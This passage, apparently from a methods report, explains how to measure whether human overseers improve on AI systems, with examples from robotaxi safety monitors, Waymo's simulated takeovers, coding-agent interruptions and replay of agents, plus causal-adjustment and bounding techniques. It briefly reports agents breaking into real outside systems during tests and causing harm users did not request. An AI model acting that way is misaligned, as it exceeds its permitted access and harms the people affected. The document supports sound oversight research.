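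The SFMTA observed that hard braking can show either an excellent response to something nobody could have foreseen or a failure to drive cautiously in the first place. The agency still supported collecting the data as an early sign of crash risk. It objected to the 35 mph floor because San Francisco has almost no streets with a limit that high, even though more automated driving had taken place there than anywhere else in the state. The DMV kept the floor, reasoning that unexpected braking is more dangerous at higher speeds and that including lower speeds would capture too many harmless maneuvers.

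### Safety monitors

The crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis reflects both the software and the human safety monitors in the cars, so reading it as a property of the software alone is a mistake. Tesla launched the service with these monitors in Austin in June 2025. TechSpot reported that they had a kill switch and could override the system. By mid-January 2026 the fleet had driven an estimated 800,000 miles and had 14 crashes, or one every 57,000 miles. Fortune (2026) compared this with one minor collision every 229,000 miles for the average driver, a figure from Tesla's own safety report, and with one crash every 500,000 miles, a figure from federal guidelines.

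These 14 crashes are the ones that happened with a monitor on board. Let $a$ be the number of crashes the software would have had alone over the same miles, $c$ the share of them that monitors prevented, and $h$ the number of new crashes that human interventions caused. Then

$$\text{recorded crashes} = a(1 - c) + h$$

If the monitors neither prevented nor caused any crashes, the software alone would have had 14 crashes. If they prevented half of its crashes and caused none, it would have had 28. If they prevented 90% and caused none, it would have had 140, or one every 5,700 miles. If they prevented none but caused two of the 14, it would have had 12. The recorded crash rate is consistent with all four cases. When the fleet had covered only 250,000 miles, Electrek pointed out that there were no data on how often the monitors prevented crashes.

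The comparison with human drivers is still somewhat informative. The monitors probably prevented more crashes than they caused, in which case the software alone was worse than the figure suggests. A poor record with a monitor is therefore stronger evidence against the software than a good record would be in its favor. The bigger doubt is whether the crash counts are comparable, because Tesla has to report some very minor crashes, including ones in which another driver hits a stationary robotaxi, and statistics on human drivers may miss many of these.

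Removing the monitors does not solve the problem by itself, because a month without an at-fault crash means little without the number of miles driven. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) covered two incidents involving unsupervised cars from mid-June to mid-July 2026, and in both, another car hit a stationary Tesla. But Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* reported that the active fleet was small and shrinking.

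Even with the mileage, a comparison of cars with and without monitors would again be confounded by indication. A sensible company removes monitors first where it trusts the software most, on familiar streets and in good weather. The cars that keep their monitors would then drive in harder conditions and crash more often, even if the monitors worked well.

### Remote assistance

A car with nobody inside may still depend on remote staff. California distinguishes a *remote driver*, who steers or brakes from a distance, from a *remote assistant*, who advises the car or gives it a new goal while the software keeps driving. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recounts that much of the attention at a US Senate hearing on self-driving cars went to the acknowledgment that staff outside the country were supporting robotaxis in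 this way. The crash rate of such a fleet measures the software and its remote staff together, just as the Austin figure measures the software and its monitors together.

The new immobilization reports say something about this help, but mostly about the times it failed. A company must state whether remote assistance tried to move the car before someone drove it or towed it away. If an assistant's advice gets a stuck car moving after a minute, the event does not seem to meet the definition, because nobody had to drive or retrieve the car. An analyst who used the reports to judge remote assistants would see their failures and few of their successes. (The form does list "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as a possible ending, so the DMV may expect some of these events too. The definition and the form do not fit together well.)

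A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 shows how many long stops could go unreported. With traffic signals out, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. According to the California Assembly paper, the cars completed their trips and returned to their depot. A car that did so without a human driver would arguably not count as immobilized, however long it had blocked the street. Two days before the power cut, the SFMTA had warned that a car could wait 10, 20 or 30 minutes for remote help without its operator having to report it.

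### The case for keeping disengagement data

Claims Journal (2020) called the California figures a selective snapshot, but also the only standardized measure of the technology then available to the US public. Disengagements also have the advantage of being much more common than crashes. California now requires most companies to complete 50,000 test miles before they can remove the driver. At one crash every 500,000 miles, an average human would complete 50,000 miles without a crash about 90% of the time, and a driver who crashed five times as often would do so about 61% of the time. A crash-free record over that distance is therefore weak evidence of safe driving. At Nuro's 2025 rate, the same distance would produce about 77 disengagements, enough to look for patterns.

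Disengagement records can help engineers find faults even without a fair comparison between companies. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated system shutting down. Investigators traced the shutdown to a tiny rounding discrepancy that the software had misread as an error in the car's location, and the company fixed the code. They learned of this fault through a crash, but engineers could find a similar one earlier by checking a log of unexplained shutdowns. For finding faults, the written cause of each disengagement is more useful than the total number, and it matters little whether the driver reacted ideally.

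A company can also use the data to track one fleet over time, if it keeps the routes, driver instructions and counting rule the same. If takeovers on a fixed loop jump from 20 to 60 per 10,000 miles after a software update, engineers have good reason to suspect the update. A fall is harder to interpret. The software may have improved, or the drivers may have come to trust it and started taking over too late, as B's inattentive drivers did. One way to check is to have reviewers who don't know which version was driving watch recordings from before and after the update and mark every moment when a driver should have taken over, including those when nobody did.

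## Finding out what the AI would have done

When a person overrides an AI, the log doesn't include the result the AI would have achieved, but evaluators can sometimes recover it. They can look up an answer the AI had already given, simulate what a car would have done in the seconds after a driver took the wheel, or restart a copy of a software agent from the moment someone interrupted it. Looking up an answer is the easiest of these, and restarting an agent is usually the hardest.

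### Scoring stored answers

Suppose a program reads chest X-rays and passes its doubtful cases to radiologists, but also saves its own readings of those cases. Once the hospital learns which patients were ill, it can mark both readings of each deferred X-ray right or wrong. It then has both potential outcomes and needs no statistical model to estimate a missing one.

Palomba and colleagues analyze this situation, in which the evaluator has the AI's answer to every case and the human's answer to the deferred ones. (For evaluators who lack the AI's answers to deferred cases, they propose comparing cases near the cutoff, which a later section covers.) Their estimate of the effect on deferred cases is

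$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n_1} \sum_{i:\, D_i = 1} \left[ \mathbf{1}\{h_i = y_i\} - \mathbf{1}\{f_i = y_i\} \right]$$

where $n_1$ is the number of deferred cases, $h_i$ is the human's answer, $f_i$ the AI's and $y_i$ the truth. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. A case therefore adds 1 if only the human was right, subtracts 1 if only the AI was right, and otherwise adds nothing. The formula counts correct answers instead of errors, so a positive number favors the human.

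With stored answers, the manager in the 10,000-case example could have sorted the good overseers' 1,000 overridden cases like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Human right** | 561 | 212 | 773 |
| **Human wrong** | 77 | 150 | 227 |
| **Total** | 638 | 362 | 1,000 |

Overrides raised accuracy by (212 − 77) / 1,000, or 13.5 points, a gain the ordinary log did not show. The standard error is about 1.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 17 points. The 711 cases in which the human and the AI were both right or both wrong add nothing to the estimated gain, however hard they were.

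Palomba and colleagues applied the formula to four real datasets and one simulated one, using seven deferral systems. They varied the *coverage*, the minimum share of cases the system must leave to the AI. To get 90% coverage, they set the cutoff at the 90th percentile of the deferral scores in a separate validation sample, so only about the highest-scoring tenth of cases went to humans.

The 29.5-point gain for hate speech described earlier came at 90% coverage. For a set of everyday images, the gain on deferred cases was 1.9 points when humans decided everything and 26.5 points at 90% coverage. In both datasets, the score was good at picking out the cases where a human would do better.

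On galaxy images, by contrast, humans were less accurate than the AI on the cases they received at coverages below 70%, so deferral made the results worse. At 80% and 90% coverage, humans were 6.8 and 9.6 points more accurate. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral would not improve on full automation here, because neither gain was statistically significant. But they had corrected for 665 tests, which required a p-value below 0.000075, and these gains had p-values of 0.047 and 0.036. Missing such a strict threshold hardly shows that deferral is useless, and the gains are weak evidence that it helps at high coverage.

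Researchers can average the same differences within groups of patients. At 80% coverage, deferring chest X-rays raised accuracy on the deferred cases by 20.9 points overall. As described earlier, the gain was clear for men but uncertain for women.

Paired scores can also show what a human would add to another safeguard. In the experiment with 1,053 dangerous commands, Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on the same commands that the testers saw:

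| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The reviewer caught 89% of the commands, far more than the testers did. Of the 116 commands that got past the reviewer, testers blocked 6, or about 5%. If they had behaved the same way as a second check behind the reviewer, they would have added very little. But every command in the test was dangerous, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the test doesn't show how often the reviewer or the testers would block a safe command.

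### When the scores are wrong

The method fails badly if the overseer's decision is also treated as the correct answer, as when a platform counts a post as hate speech because a moderator removed it. In the 10,000-case example, the bad overseers made 497 errors where the AI would have made 362. Suppose the answers are all yes or no, and that only the AI was wrong in 100 of these cases, only the overseers in 235, and both in 262. If the overseers' answers are treated as correct, all 335 disagreements count as AI errors and the overseers have a perfect record. They appear to have prevented 335 errors, although they added a net 135.

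The correct answer should therefore come from a later event, such as a biopsy or a repaid loan, or from reviewers who see neither the AI's answer nor the human's. Some later events can occur only after one of the decisions, which leaves no outcome to check after the other. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

The human's answer may also depend on the AI's. If a radiologist reads the program's diagnosis first, scoring both answers still shows whether the final diagnosis improved on the program's, but not how well the radiologist would do alone. The hospital therefore can't use the scores to predict what would happen if it hid the program's diagnosis in deferred cases. And if the reviewers who determine the correct diagnosis have seen the program's answer, they may accept its mistakes.

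Evaluators who have no stored copy of the AI's answer can often run the model again on the same input. They should use the version that was in service at the time. If developers have since trained the model on the overseers' corrections, the new version will do unusually well on the cases where people overrode the old one, and the overrides will look unnecessary.

### Waymo's simulated takeovers

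A stored diagnosis is simple to score because the patient's disease does not depend on what the program wrote. Driving is harder to score because a car's next move affects what happens around it. Once a driver takes the wheel, the move the automated system would have made never happens, and neither do other people's reactions to it.

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the robotaxi company simulated what its cars would have done if the operator had not taken over. They studied 6.1 million miles that the cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel, and 65,000 miles without one.

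For each disengagement, Waymo gave its driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data, and simulated where the car would have gone. Waymo used the software version that had been driving at the time, because later versions had benefited from lessons from the same disengagements.

The next step was to check whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of anyone else. An overlap didn't necessarily mean a crash. In one hypothetical case, the software slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. The car behind keeps its speed in the recording, so it collides with the slowing Waymo in the simulation, though a real driver would probably have braked.

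Wherever the paths overlapped, Waymo therefore replaced the other person's recorded path with one from a model of how people avoid collisions. The model allowed for reaction time and limits on braking and swerving, and Waymo had calibrated it on real collisions and near misses. If there was still a collision, analysts estimated its severity from the speed and angle of impact.

The result was 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. Waymo expected none to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. Eight were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of those were simulated. In two of the 29 simulated cases, the car had hit something after the operator took over, but the simulation predicted a moderately worse impact without the takeover. If the simulations are right, operators prevented 27 contacts and made two milder.

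These figures are much more useful than a count of takeovers. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact, so there must have been at least 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles on average. Waymo counted every switch out of automated mode, including routine ones. Anyone who credited the operators with avoiding a crash at each disengagement would have overstated their contribution about a thousandfold.

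A fair assessment of the operators would also subtract contacts that happened only because an operator took over, but the division into 18 real and 29 simulated contacts does not identify these. The figures also do not describe how an ordinary driver would perform, because Waymo chose operators with good driving records, trained them, and monitored them for drowsiness.

### Whether simulated road users react like real ones

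The outcome of a simulated takeover can depend entirely on what analysts assume about other people. In one of Waymo's cases, a car was coming the wrong way down the street at night. In the simulation, the Waymo braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 mph, because the analysts assumed the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. That assumption is reasonable, but if the driver had looked up in time and swerved, the result would have been a near miss instead of a serious crash.

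Simulations can also miss crashes. Waymo's model produced a single response to each situation, and Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some events simulated without contact could have been real collisions if the other driver had been distracted. They suggest assigning probabilities to a range of outcomes for each takeover. For instance, if the other driver would have braked in time in 70% of such situations, the takeover would count as 0.3 of a prevented crash.

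Takeovers look more useful than they were if simulated road users react too little, and less useful than they were if simulated road users react too well. Recent studies have found both problems.

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an automated car departs from the recorded drive. The researchers built 2,636 scenarios in which other vehicles had to respond, and checked that reasonable drivers could avoid the conflict. When the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements instead, the car was in a collision in 83% of scenarios. The figure would be lower for ordinary takeovers, because the researchers picked scenarios that would cause trouble. It still shows why Waymo could not rely on recorded paths alone.

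Simulators trained on real traffic did better. With the best one, about 14 vehicles per 100 scenarios were at fault for hitting the automated car, compared with 98 when vehicles repeated the recording. But the same simulator caused only about one such collision per 100 scenarios when it also controlled the automated car, as it would in a popular realism test. A good score on such a test is therefore a poor guide to how simulated drivers respond to a car the simulator doesn't control. One simulator predicted recorded positions less accurately than another, with an average error of 2.5 meters against 1.9, but caused less than a quarter as many collisions.

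Other simulators make driving too easy. A 2025 study by Hagedorn and colleagues, summarized in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), replaced rule-based traffic with vehicles that had learned to react. The driving programs' scores fell by different amounts, which changed their ranking. An evaluator using the rule-based traffic would have thought the AI needed less help than it did.

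Rare behavior is especially easy to miss. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compared simulated crash rates with real ones. A model that drew variations in driving from a bell curve produced significantly too few crashes, while one that made extreme actions more common produced crash rates that did not differ significantly from the real ones.

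Small visual details can matter because a modern driving system responds to camera images. In *Making the World React Realistically*, Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a simulator whose vehicles have working brake lights and turn signals. The lights affected how the automated car drove in a quarter of the scenarios. A simulator without working brake lights may therefore mispredict the AI's behavior as well as people's.

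Hu and colleagues also compared how simulated and recorded vehicles interact, including how close they were to a collision when they began to react and how hard they braked. Their simulator's results diverged from the recordings 85% less than the best earlier simulator's did.

Waabi, a self-driving company, points out that a simulator can match real averages and still be wrong about individual cases. It could predict the right number of crashes, say 30 in 1,000 takeovers, but be wrong about which takeovers mattered. That simulator would be useless for comparing two drivers. Waabi therefore has a vehicle drive the same scenario in reality and in simulation, and measures how closely the two drives agree.

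Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reported that Waabi's simulator scored 99.7% on this test. That is impressive, but crashes are so rare that even a small error rate can produce more errors than there are crashes. If the simulator were wrong about 0.3% of Waymo's 29,000 or more takeovers, that would be at least 87 errors, three times the number of simulated contacts. In the same article, the safety specialist Philip Koopman objects that in such systems "You have AI talking to AI" and asks where the ground truth is.

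Companies could check the simulator against drives in which nobody took over. They could start it at a random moment, have it predict the next ten seconds, and compare the prediction with what happened. Most of those moments would be easier than the ones that prompt a takeover, so evaluators should focus on close calls in which the driver chose not to take over. Staged encounters on a test track could cover situations too dangerous to test on public roads.

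Guidelines from the United Nations body that sets vehicle rules recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any extrapolation beyond the situations used for validation, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026). Simulating a takeover often requires such extrapolation, since drivers intervene when something unusual is happening.

Waymo's companion paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), states that neither simulation alone nor driving alone can support a confident decision that a car is ready. The company still relies heavily on simulation. Waymo (2026) describes a newer system that can replay an encounter with different driving, for example to test whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.

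### How often people interrupt software agents

Software agents, which carry out tasks by running commands or using other programs, give overseers many chances to step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted it in 5% of turns, where a turn is the work the agent does between one stop and the next. More experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. Newer users let the agent act without any advance approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

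In the same company's later figures, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. A reviewer's effort seems to depend on what the system asks them to review, so an estimate of how much people help with plans shouldn't be applied to permission requests.

Cursor, another coding tool, has an automated reviewer that blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. Most blocks never reach a person because the agent finds another way to proceed, but users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. These interruptions resemble deferrals more than overrides because the system determines when the user is asked.

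Interruption counts have the same weakness as disengagement counts, because people interrupt for many reasons. Anthropic used its own model to classify 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 14% came from users who had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. An evaluator checking whether interruptions prevented errors should leave out that last group, and should count time as well as errors when the agent was slow.

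Users also interrupt more often on complex tasks, so comparing interrupted tasks with the rest is confounded by indication. Comparisons between modes of oversight have a related problem. Among sessions its safety system flagged, Anthropic found serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. But users chose their own mode, and the sessions in each group may have involved different work.

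### Restarting the agent from the same point

With software, an evaluator can often return to the moment of the override, which is impossible with a car on the road. This requires a copy of everything the agent was working with when the person stepped in, including files, databases and the conversation so far. The evaluator then runs one copy of the agent with the person's correction and another without it, and applies the same test to both results.

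Suppose a company studies 200 interruptions of a coding agent. In its logs, the finished code passes the tests in 74% of interrupted tasks and 90% of the others, so interrupting looks harmful. The company then restarts the agent ten times from each interruption, five with the user's correction and five without. The code passes in 740 of the 1,000 runs with the correction and 560 of the 1,000 without it, so the interruptions raised the success rate by 18 percentage points. They looked harmful because the agent, left alone, would have passed only 56% of the tasks that people interrupted.

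The copies must run in isolation, because the agent that continues without the correction may do what alarmed the user, such as deleting a database. Several companies' agents broke into real outside systems during tests in 2026, and Anthropic traced some of its own cases to a misconfiguration that connected the test to the internet.

Each interruption needs several runs because an agent can behave differently each time. If an agent has an even chance of success with or without help, a single pair of runs will make the correction appear to rescue the task a quarter of the time and ruin it another quarter. Repeating the runs averages out this luck, but it does not add new interruptions. The company in the example has 2,000 runs but only 200 independent cases, so it should calculate its margin of error from the 200.

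*Bridge Evidence* (2026) replays search agents after removing one document from their results and attributes any later difference to that document "and to nothing else." This attribution is correct only if the agent would do exactly the same thing again when replayed with no document removed.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how much chance can affect the outcome of a run. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails, and collected 62 runs in which an agent had failed its task. They restored each run to a randomly chosen step and let the agent repeat its original action and continue. 27.7% of these continuations succeeded. An evaluator who compared a corrected run with the recorded failure would credit the correction with all the recoveries that would have happened without it.

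Canale and Soulis use the agent's own action as a control for each correction. The evaluator restores the same step, repeats the agent's action, and subtracts its success rate from the correction's. They run each version five times and check that the restored system reproduces every recorded observation exactly.

The placebo can reveal harm that would not be visible in an ordinary log. In one failed run, the agent had not sent a customer a complete email. Several AI models, asked to fix the run with a single action, rewrote the email. The agent then succeeded in five runs out of five, compared with one out of five for the placebo. Another model instead changed a refund at the step before. The agent failed all five times after that change but succeeded in three of five placebo runs. The change had ruined a task with a fair chance of success, but in an ordinary log it would look like a failed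 attempt to save a task that was going to fail anyway.

In a second test, AI models supervised the runs live, without knowing which would fail, and could replace one action before it took effect. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, raised the success rate by 45.5 points in the 62 runs heading for failure and by 0.8 points in 25 runs heading for success. After subtracting 5 points for each intervention, the average benefit was 29.1 points per run.

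That average depends on the mix of runs, because 71% of them were heading for a failure the agent would rarely have avoided on its own. If only 10% of a company's runs were like that, the same supervisor would gain about 4.4 points per run. A company should therefore replay a sample of its real interruptions rather than a collection of known failures. The supervisors were also AI models, so the figures do not show how well people would do.

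A model that was good at explaining a failure afterward was not necessarily good at preventing it. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points when it saw the whole failed run and chose where to intervene, but only 30.6 when it had to decide live. If the same is true of people, asking overseers to review old cases will overstate how much they help in real time.

### When a failing agent is worth rescuing

Researchers can also use replay to test whether overseers should step in wherever the risk of failure is highest. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) returned agents to the same point in a simulated household task and tried continuing, handing the task to an expert program, and quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. When quitting was best, the expert program usually couldn't have completed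 the task either, so its effort would have been wasted.

The researchers then trained a controller on the results of these trials and tested it on 300 new tasks, with a stronger AI model taking over when asked. It handed over 35% of tasks, and 45% succeeded. A controller that relied on the risk of failure handed over 48%, and only 37% succeeded. Handing over fewer but better-chosen tasks gave better results. The helper was again a model, not a person.

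They ran each option only once in their main data and checked the effect of chance by repeating a sample five times. The best option changed in 4.2% of household cases and 8.3% of cases in a simulated science laboratory, mostly where two options were nearly tied. Single runs were good enough for comparing controllers in that study, but they would be a poor basis for telling an overseer that a particular override was a mistake.

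### What a copy leaves out

A copied agent loses access to the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. If the isolated copy asks a question and nobody answers, it may fail for a reason that would not have applied in the original session. The evaluator could have another person or a model play the user, but the result then depends on how well the substitute imitates the user. The branch with the correction has the same problem if the real user went on to give the agent several more instructions.

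Outside services cause a similar problem. The evaluator can store the web pages and replies that the agent received before the interruption, but the copy may request a page that the original never opened or send a customer a message that the original never sent. The evaluator then has to invent the response, just as Waymo had to model the driver behind. Replay is therefore most reliable for tasks that use only files and databases the evaluator can copy, such as fixing a program that has its own tests.

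*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, includes a template for testing an alternative action, such as blocking a command or asking for approval. The template records the exact point where the runs diverge and whether the outcome was executed, validated or only estimated. Evaluators of overrides could record the same details for every case and report the executed outcomes separately, so that readers can see how much of the result depends on invented replies.

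## Adjusting for difficulty and bounding the remaining bias

Many organizations have only an old log, with no stored answers, simulator or saved copy of the system to restart. An evaluator can still use similar cases that the overseers left alone to estimate how the AI would have done in the cases they overrode, and then work out how wrong that estimate could be.

### Comparing like with like

The simplest method, *stratification*, groups cases by how difficult they looked before anyone stepped in and compares humans with the AI within each group. Suppose the log in the 10,000-case example labels every case easy or hard. Among hard cases, the good overseers erred in 225 of 900 (25%) and the AI in 40 of 100 (40%). Among easy cases, both erred in 2%. Nine-tenths of the overrides were in hard cases, so the estimated effect on the error rate in overridden cases is 0.9 × (−15) + 0.1 × 0 = −13.5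 points, which matches the true effect.

*Matching* pairs each overridden case with a similar one that the AI decided. *Inverse-probability weighting* keeps every case but counts some more heavily than others. Both usually rely on a *propensity score*, $e(x)$, which is the probability that overseers take a case with recorded features $x$. To estimate the effect on overridden cases, the evaluator gives each case left to the AI the weight

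$$w(x) = \frac{e(x)}{1 - e(x)}$$

The overseers took 90% of the hard cases, so each hard case they left to the AI gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9. Each easy case they left gets a weight of 1/89. The weighted cases have the same mix as the overridden ones, 900 hard and 100 easy, and contain 9 × 40 + 178/89 = 362 errors, the number the AI would have made on the overridden cases.

With only two groups, weighting is another form of stratification. It becomes useful when the log has too many features to sort cases into groups, perhaps dozens, so a statistical model has to estimate the score.

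This estimate is less precise than one from stored answers because it depends almost entirely on how the AI did in 100 hard cases. The standard error is about 4.6 points instead of 1.6, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 4.5 to 22.5 points of improvement.

### When few comparison cases remain

All three methods need *overlap*, meaning that cases of each kind sometimes go to the human and sometimes to the AI. If the overseers had taken 990 of the 1,000 hard cases, each of the ten left to the AI would count 99 times. If the AI got four of those ten wrong, its true error rate on hard cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. If the overseers had taken all 1,000, there would be no hard cases handled by the AI to compare with theirs.

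*Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* distinguishes gaps in the data that arise by chance from gaps created by a rule, such as a guideline that rules out clot-dissolving drugs more than 24 hours after a stroke. More data can fill only the gaps that arise by chance. Deferral creates a gap by rule, because the AI never decides a case above the cutoff.

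Analysts often drop cases that have no counterpart. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* warns that this changes what they are estimating. If a matching program uses each AI case once, only 100 of the 900 overridden hard cases get a match. The average over those 100 and the 100 easy overrides is −7.5 points. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (2025) used *overlap weighting* to compare clinicians with and without an AI note-taker. This method weights each overridden case by its chance of having been left to the AI, and each AI case by its chance of having been overridden. Here it gives −7.1 points. Both numbers are right for cases that could easily have been either overridden or left to the AI, but they understate the effect of the past overrides by almost half.

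It is often better to keep the cases that have no comparison and assume the worst about those alone, as *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) proposes. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 overridden hard cases involved a rare fault for which overseers always step in. The AI might have made anywhere from 0 to 200 errors in those. In the other 800, the comparison still works and gives 282 AI errors. The AI would therefore have made between 282 and 482 errors in total, and the overseers made 227, so overriding lowered the error rate by 5.5 to 25.5 percentage points. Overriding helped even if the AI would have made no errors in the 200 rare-fault cases.

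### Hidden reasons and later consequences

Adjustment corrects only for the difficulty that the log records. Stratifying the bad overseers' log gives an estimate that overriding added 135 errors. But the same log could come from the overseers who prevented 225 errors by spotting the hard cases that the AI was about to get wrong, and for them the adjusted estimate has the wrong sign.

The best remedy is to record more of what the overseer knows. A 2026 protocol for a study of colorectal cancer, *Geriatric Assessment–Based Stratification to Evaluate Treatment Intensity, Quality of Life, and Survival*, has doctors record their main reason for choosing a treatment. The researchers will still describe the results as associations, since a stated reason may leave out much of what the doctor noticed. Overseers could likewise record a reason and a difficulty rating before they know the outcome of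 the case.

The adjustment should leave out any variable that the override changed. Suppose remote operators prevent crashes by slowing cars down. Slow cars crash 2% of the time and fast cars 10%. After a takeover, 90% of cars are slow, compared with 20% of similar cars without one, so the crash rate is 2.8% with a takeover and 8.4% without. An analyst who compares only cars moving at the same speed will find no difference, because adjusting for speed removes the benefit of slowing the cars down.

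A study of dialysis patients shows how hard it is to avoid these problems with real records. The Anemia Control Model is a neural network that suggests monthly drug doses, which doctors can accept or reject. *Usage of the Anemia Control Model Is Associated with Reduced Hospitalization Risk* (Garbelli, Baro Salvador and colleagues, 2024) compared patients whose doctors had accepted more than 65% of its suggestions with patients at clinics that did not use it. This excluded patients whose doctors often overrode the system from the first group, while similar patients remained in the second. To correct for this, the researchers matched patients on the estimated probability that a doctor would consistently accept the advice. After matching, patients whose doctors had accepted most of the suggestions had 74.3 hospital stays per 100 patient-years, compared with 86.7 for patients at clinics without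 the model.

This result is weak evidence that accepting the AI's advice kept patients out of the hospital. The matching left large differences between the groups. About 75% of the AI group received online hemodiafiltration, an intensive form of dialysis, compared with about 20% of the other group. Garbelli and colleagues could not adjust for this because the clinics with the AI were largely the ones that favored this treatment. They also failed to match 1,167 patients from the AI group, who had even fewer hospital stays. They averaged each patient's blood tests over the same 180 days in which doctors were accepting or rejecting the AI's suggestions, so the matching adjusted for hemoglobin levels that the AI's doses may have changed. The researchers work for the company that makes the system, and they acknowledge that hidden confounding may remain.

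### Bounds without a comparison group

An evaluator who doubts every comparison can still calculate the best and worst cases. The good overseers erred in 22.7% of the cases they took. The AI would have erred in somewhere between none and all of them, so with $h$ for the overseers' error rate,

$$h - 1 \;\le\; E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid D = 1] \;\le\; h$$

The effect of overriding lies between a 77.3-point decrease in the error rate and a 22.7-point increase. According to *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015), Robins and Manski independently derived such bounds for the average effect over all cases, in 1989 and 1990. Like theirs, these bounds always include zero, so they can never establish whether overriding helped. They do limit how much harm it could have done, because 1,000 overrides with 227 errors cannot have added more than 227 errors. Bounds can stay wide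 even with experimental data, as in a study of bail decisions covered later.

We can narrow the range by assuming that the overridden cases were at least as hard for the AI as the rest, as they should be if overseers step in when they sense trouble. The AI erred in 2.4% of the cases it kept, so if it would have done no better on the overridden ones, overriding added at most 22.7 − 2.4 = 20.3 points to the error rate on those cases. This equals the gap in the naive comparison, which is therefore the worst possible result for the overseers under this assumption.

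The assumption is much more informative when applied within each difficulty group. If the AI would have erred in at least 40% of the overridden hard cases and at least 2% of the overridden easy ones, it would have made at least 362 errors, and the good overseers prevented at least 135 errors. For the bad overseers, the same reasoning shows only that they added at most 135 errors, so they may have helped.

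It fails for overseers who prefer obvious cases. The careless overseers described earlier had a logged error rate of 4.0%, against the AI's 6.2%, so it would imply that they lowered the error rate by at least 2.2 points, when they actually doubled it.

The evaluator can also report the AI error rate at which overrides break even and let readers judge whether the AI would have exceeded it. The good overseers helped if the AI would have erred in more than 22.7% of the cases they took, about 9.4 times its error rate elsewhere. This is plausible because most of the overridden cases were hard, and the AI erred in 40% of the hard cases it did decide. The break-even rate for the bad overseers is 49.7%, so they helped only if they picked out cases that were even harder for the AI than the hard ones it kept. Unlike the naive comparison, these figures give good reason to trust the good overseers and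 doubt the bad ones.

### Limiting what the overseer could have known

Between assuming that the log records everything relevant and assuming nothing, an evaluator can assume that hidden information affected the overseers' choices only up to some limit. The most common way to do this is the *marginal sensitivity model*, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. Applied to the AI's missing results, it says that

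$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{P(D=1 \mid x, y)\,/\,P(D=0 \mid x, y)}{P(D=1 \mid x)\,/\,P(D=0 \mid x)} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

$x$ is what the log records about a case, and $y$ is the result the AI would have had. The denominator is the odds of an override among all cases with the same record. The numerator is the odds among only the cases with that record that the AI would have gotten wrong, or only those it would have gotten right, depending on $y$. If $\Gamma$ is 1, overseers knew nothing relevant that isn't in the log. If $\Gamma$ is 2, information missing from the log could have doubled or halved the odds of an override.

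*Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to connect such odds to results. In a group of cases with the same record, the limit means that the AI's error rate on overridden cases can be at most $\Gamma$ times higher or lower than its error rate on the others. The same holds for its rate of correct results. For the good overseers' hard cases, where the AI erred in 40% of those it kept, this gives:

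| Limit $\Gamma$ | AI's possible error rate in overridden hard cases | Effect of overriding, in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40% | −15 |
| 1.2 | 33% to 48% | −23 to −8 |
| 1.6 | 25% to 62.5% | −37.5 to 0 |
| 3 | 13% to 80% | −55 to +12 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | −75 to +25 |

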